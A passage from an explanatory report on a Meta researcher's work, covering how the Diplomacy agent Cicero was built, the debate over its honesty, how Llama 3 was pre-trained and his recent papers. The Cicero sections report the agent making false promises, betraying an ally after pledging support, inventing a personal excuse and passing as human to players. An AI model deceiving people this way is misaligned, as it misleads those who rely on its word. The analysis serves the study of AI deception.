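2. It picks a move for the recipient, choosing the one that helps Cicero most among those the recipient might plausibly make. The two moves together are the intent.
3. The language model writes a message to fit the intent, the board and the conversation so far. It has 2.7 billion parameters, and the team pre-trained it with BART's method before fine-tuning it on 40,408 human games.
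4. Filters discard bad drafts. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, and other filters look for messages that contradict the intent or would hurt Cicero's position.
5. Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message. At the end of the turn it plays its latest plan.

Training the language model to follow intents required labelling each human message with the moves it expressed. The moves players actually made would have been poor labels, because players lie and change their minds. According to the *Supplementary Materials* to the paper (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), the team instead trained a separate model to predict moves from conversations, leaving out the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest. They identified these turns by how likely a message such as "you lied to me last turn" was to follow. That model then labelled each message with the moves a truthful speaker would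 make. A false promise of support would usually get the label "support", so the language model learned to promise support when the plan was to give it.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league with five-minute negotiations. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It placed in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won a tournament of 21 participants. The players did not know that they were facing an AI, and only one mentioned suspecting it, in a chat after a game.

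### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Lewis went further in a social media post, saying that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies, as quoted in *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023). A later LessWrong essay, *we need to talk about cicero*, quotes another part of the post, "sometimes it changes its mind". The team took the same position in a Reddit Q&A, where MetaAI_Official wrote that Cicero "does not intentionally lie" but may not do what it had discussed.

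According to Vice's *Meta's board gaming AI learned not to lie*, the designers chose honesty partly because strong players rely on alliances and lie less than casual ones. Lewis's co-author Noam Brown was more guarded than Lewis. Screenshot's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans* quotes Brown as saying that the team filtered out the most extreme deception but that the bot would sometimes "strategically leave out information".

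Park and colleagues searched the game logs and found what they call premeditated deception, betrayal and plain lies. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of a goal other than the truth, and this definition does not require an intention to deceive. Lewis's claim was about intention, so part of the disagreement is over what counts as deception. The rest depends on three questions: whether messages were false when Cicero sent them, whether its plans changed afterwards, and whether its training rewarded falsehood.

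Some of Cicero's messages were false when it sent them. After its servers went down for ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The language model had copied the way people chat about their lives during games, so this probably wasn't strategic. Brown and colleagues knew of the problem and had blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone", that tended to appear in such inventions. The model also made mistakes about its own plans. Experts judged 93% of its messages consistent with the plan before filtering, and the filter for contradictions caught 65% of the contradictions in a small test.

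In the most serious case, which Park and colleagues call premeditated, Cicero was playing France. It agreed with Germany to attack in the North Sea, promised England that it would defend England there, and then told Germany that they were ready. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal before it made the promise. *we need to talk about cicero* concedes that the plan could technically have changed between messages, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception.

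The technical defence is stronger than it sounds because Cicero planned again after every message, and in these fast games a separate machine ran the conversation with each player. The order of the messages therefore doesn't show which plan Cicero had when it wrote to England. The intent behind each message covered only Cicero's moves and the recipient's, so it could not include a plan to make England believe something false. The claim that the deception was "premeditated" is therefore unproven, though England was misled either way.

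**Changed plans.** This happened by design. When Cicero chose its own move, it gave some weight to keeping its word, but very little:

$$\text{choose the } a \text{ that maximises}\quad u(a) + 0.003 \ln \tau(a)$$

Here $u(a)$ is the expected share of the final score and $\tau(a)$ is how likely the move is, given the conversation. If the conversation makes keeping a promise ten times as likely as breaking it, Cicero will still break it when doing so raises its expected share by more than 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007. That is about a twentieth of an average player's share, 0.143.

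Cicero's promises about later turns were even weaker, because the planner chose moves only for the current turn and a model that imitates people filled in the rest of the intent. When Cicero offered a lasting peace, it was writing what a human might plausibly offer, without a plan of its own for those later turns. This may explain another of Park and colleagues' examples, in which Cicero, playing Austria, made a non-aggression agreement with Russia and later attacked.

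So Lewis's claim holds only in a narrow sense. Cicero's design made its messages match its current plan most of the time, but the planner could still deliberately attack an ally when that scored better, which is what most players mean by a backstab.

Reinforcement learning did not reward Cicero for false messages, because the self-play games contained no messages. The language model learned only to imitate people, whereas in "Deal or No Deal?" the final score directly shaped the agent's words. Cicero's training never tried out different ways of talking to see which won more. This counts against an argument in *we need to talk about cicero* that Cicero's mix of honesty and deception must be close to the best one for winning, because Cicero was optimised to win.

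One of Cicero's filters did use a reward during play. In sensitive situations, Cicero drafted eight messages and estimated how each would change the recipient's moves, and so its own expected score. It then dropped the worst three and picked at random from the rest. This was meant to keep Cicero from giving away its plans, for example by warning a player of an attack. The team tuned the filter to apply only about 15% of the time. The filter could not invent lies, but it did favour messages that left an opponent misinformed, such as a false reassurance that the language model happened to write.

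### How often it broke its word

Park and colleagues give examples of deception but don't say how often it occurred. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured its frequency in 24 new games between Cicero and people. They used a language tool to extract the moves promised in each message, then compared these with the moves the sender made. They thank Lewis for his insights into how Cicero communicates.

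| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 0.76% |
| People to Cicero | 1.2% |
| People to people | 1.5% |

By this measure, people broke their word about twice as often as Cicero. The measure is rough, since only about half of the cases it flagged were real. It also covers only promises of particular moves and misses broken alliances, which Park and colleagues stress.

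The players had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies but only 7.1% of messages from other people. Some of this difference may be distrust of a machine, because unlike the league players in 2022, they knew that a bot was in the game, and they became good at spotting it. They were also poor at detecting lies, and correctly identified only five by other people.

Cicero was also less persuasive than the human players. People adopted 10.9% of its suggestions for moves they had not been planning, compared with 21.1% of such suggestions from other people. It still won 20 of the 24 games, though it held 99 of the 168 seats and so would have won about 14 if it had only matched the humans' skill.

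In another 180 games between copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues let some copies talk and kept the others silent. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, too little to distinguish from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. These results suggest that Cicero's tactics mattered much more than its messages, although copies of Cicero may be harder to sway with words than people are. By contrast, Park and colleagues had written that repeated deception helped Cicero to an overwhelming victory in one of its games.

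### Lewis on risk and governance

Lewis does not appear to have made any public statement of his own on AI risk or governance, apart from his remarks on Cicero's honesty. The closest is the ethics section of the Cicero supplement, which he signed with the rest of the team. In it, the team warns that similar technology could be used to manipulate people, for instance to defraud them, and calls for more research on safeguards before anyone uses it in the real world. The team also explains that they did not tell players about the bot during the games because they wanted to see whether it could pass as human and expected people to treat a known AI differently. They informed all the players afterwards and asked for their consent before publishing any conversations.

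## What was his part in Llama 3, and what is his position now?

On X, Lewis also calls himself "Llama3 pre-training lead". Llama 3 is a family of language models that Meta released in 2024, the largest with 405 billion parameters. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of general text before being adapted to particular uses.

The public evidence fits his claim but doesn't prove it. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists Lewis among more than 200 core contributors, meaning people who worked on Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project. The list is alphabetical and gives no roles. The appendix to the Llama 2 paper did name the project's leaders separately from its core contributors, but Lewis was in neither group.

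The podcast Latent Space introduced Thomas Scialom as the leader of Llama 3's post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Meta does not appear to have named a leader of pre-training. Lewis had worked on pre-training since RoBERTa and BART, so the title of pre-training leader is plausible for him, but there is no public record of which decisions he made.

### How Meta pre-trained Llama 3

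**Data.** The team gathered text from the web and other sources up to the end of 2023, then discarded much of it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, they removed repeated pages, near-identical documents and any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. The last rule also deleted some good repeated text, but tests still showed strong improvements.

To find the better documents, they described the quality they wanted and used Llama 2 to check a sample of pages against that description. They then trained DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of the RoBERTa model that Lewis had co-developed, to assess the remaining pages in a similar way with less computation.

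To choose the proportions, they trained several small models on one mixture, used the results to predict how a large model would do on it, and repeated this with other mixtures. The final mixture was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English.

**Size.** A fixed amount of computing can train a large model on less text or a small model on more. The usual rule of thumb is

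$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make the prediction, and about four more to calculate how to correct it. Llama 3's budget was 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model with 200 billion parameters on about 32 trillion tokens, or one with 800 billion parameters on about 8 trillion tokens.

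To find the best point in between, the team trained small models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations. For each budget they plotted the prediction error against model size, fitted a parabola and took its lowest point. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula for how the best choice changes with the budget:

$$T(C) = A\,C^{\alpha}, \qquad A = 0.29,\; \alpha = 0.53$$

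where $C$ is the budget and $T$ is the best number of training tokens. From this they arrived at 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and settled on something close to it.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | 6 × parameters × tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Llama 2 | 70 billion | 1.8 trillion | 7.6 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3, suggested by the scaling law | 402 billion | 16.55 trillion | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
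| Llama 3, as trained | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The last row matches the budget Meta reports. It is about 50 times the figure for Llama 2, consistent with Meta's "almost 50×".

With its published values, the scaling law gives about 10.5 trillion tokens, not 16.55 trillion. Rounding explains only part of the gap, since even the largest values that round to 0.29 and 0.53 give about 14.3 trillion. At 10.5 trillion tokens, the same compute budget would suit a model of roughly 600 billion parameters.

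The result is this sensitive because the final run used 3,800 times as much computing as the largest experiment. When extrapolating that far, raising $\alpha$ from 0.53 to 0.54 increases the result by 80%. But the team also found that the parabolas flatten as computing budgets grow, so a moderate error in size should do little harm to a large model.

They also wanted to forecast the model's benchmark scores, which prediction error alone doesn't show. They estimated how the probability the model assigns to the correct answer rises with computing, and then how accuracy rises with that probability. For ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the forecast was only slightly too low.

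Meta trained the smaller Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, for much longer than is compute-optimal under the scaling law. This takes more computing in training but gives a better model for the same amount of computing needed to run it.

The main training run used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 processors (GPUs). The model was too large for one GPU, so in the main configuration the team split it across 128. Eight GPUs in each server shared the calculations within each layer, and 16 servers each handled a different set of layers. Up to 128 of these 128-GPU groups worked on different text at the same time. Each GPU performed about 400 trillion useful operations a second, around 41% of its theoretical maximum. At that rate, the full training computation would take about 67 days, excluding interruptions.

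Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in one 54-day period, about once every three hours. Because the GPUs work in step, one failure can force the whole job to restart. The team traced roughly 78% of the stops to known or suspected hardware faults. Automatic systems handled nearly all of the stops, and staff had to step in significantly only three times. The GPUs still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Midday heat also made the GPUs adjust their speed, which changed the rate of training by 1–2%.

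Training was stable, with few sudden jumps in error. To help keep it stable, the team had chosen a standard Transformer over a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only part of the network. Lewis had already worked on mixture-of-experts models as first author of *BASE Layers*, a 2021 paper on simplifying their training.

For most of its training, Llama 3 processed at most 8,192 tokens at a time. The team then raised this limit to about 128,000 in six steps, using around 800 billion training tokens. They did this late in training because the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. Wenhan Xiong, Lewis and others had already found, in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, that adding long texts later works about as well as using them from the start and takes less compute. The Llama Team also cites that paper for one of its settings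 for representing word order.

At the end of training, the team gradually reduced the size of the training updates to zero while feeding in more high-quality text. In a separate experiment, they included training problems from two mathematics benchmarks at this stage, but they kept those problems out of the real run. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on one benchmark, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by 24%, but the largest model barely improved.

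After post-training, the largest model performed about as well as GPT-4, then one of the leading models, across a range of Meta's tests.

### His papers from 2025

His author page in the ACL Anthology lists three papers from 2025, all on questions that Llama 3's designers had faced.

*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, by Nicholas Roberts, Lewis and three others, bears most directly on the choice of model size. All of them except Roberts were core contributors to Llama 3. They found that the best balance between model size and amount of training text differs between factual knowledge and code, even after they corrected for the mixture of training data. A scaling law therefore depends on the text that researchers use to measure error. A poorly chosen test set can shift the recommended number of parameters by nearly 50%, or about 200 billion for a model of Llama 3's size.

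*Byte Latent Transformer* presents a language model with no fixed vocabulary. Llama 3 divides text into tokens from a list of 128,000, whereas this model reads raw bytes (a byte is one letter in plain English text) and groups them into patches, starting a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. For example, after "The capital of France is P", the remaining letters are easy to predict, so they can share a patch and need little computation. Artidoro Pagnoni, Lewis and their co-authors matched the performance of token-based models in tests of models with up to 8 billion parameters and 4 trillion bytes of training text.

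Lewis is the last of 12 authors on *BTS*, short for Branch-Train-Stitch. The method makes several copies of one model and trains each on a specialty such as code or mathematics. It then joins them with small extra layers, the only parts trained in the final round. Users can later remove a specialist or add one with little retraining. The method gave better all-round results than other ways of merging models. Nine of the 12 authors, including Lewis, were core contributors to Llama 3, which suggests that he stayed close to that group after the 2024 release.

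### Where he works now

Lewis's profile at Facebook AI Research (FAIR) is undated, but the archived copy is from April 2024, the month Meta released the first Llama 3 models. He was already spending much of his time on a project that Meta credited to the "Llama Team, AI @ Meta", so the label "FAIR" described little of his daily work.

Since then, Meta has rebuilt its AI groups. Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, traces the change to Llama 4, which disappointed users in April 2025, while the Llama 3 models are still popular with researchers. That June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs division. Meta recruited more than 50 researchers by August and cut 600 jobs from its older AI units in October.

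Meta split Meta Superintelligence Labs into four groups in August 2025, and Yann LeCun left his post as the company's chief AI scientist in November, according to the Wikipedia article *Meta Superintelligence Labs*. The division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Two months later, Meta appointed Dawn Song as vice president of AI research (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*).

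The name FAIR remained in use through at least the first part of these changes. *Meta's loss is Thinking Machines' gain*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting on researchers who left for the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, places one of them in Meta's "FAIR division". Wang's division also has other research groups, such as TBD Lab, which the Free Press Journal's *Top-Paid Meta AI Researcher Andrew Tulloch Exits Company* (2026) mentions. So an old FAIR profile can't show which group Lewis joined, or whether he stayed through the cuts and departures.

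Meta's reports on its new models give little evidence of Lewis's current role. The title pages of the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) credit two safety and security teams and name only a contact person. Both reports are about testing finished models, so someone who worked on pre-training might not appear in them anyway.

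The latest dated source that connects Lewis with Meta is LLMpeople, a directory of AI researchers that lists him under "Meta AI" and last reviewed his entry in March 2026. It also credits him on *CWM*, a report about a language model for research on code. The listing is weak evidence that he still works at Meta, because it relies on his homepage and Google Scholar profile, and the review may only have confirmed that the links were right.

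In November 2026, his X profile named no employer. He may well still be at Meta, but no dated first-hand source shows whether he is or which group he works in.
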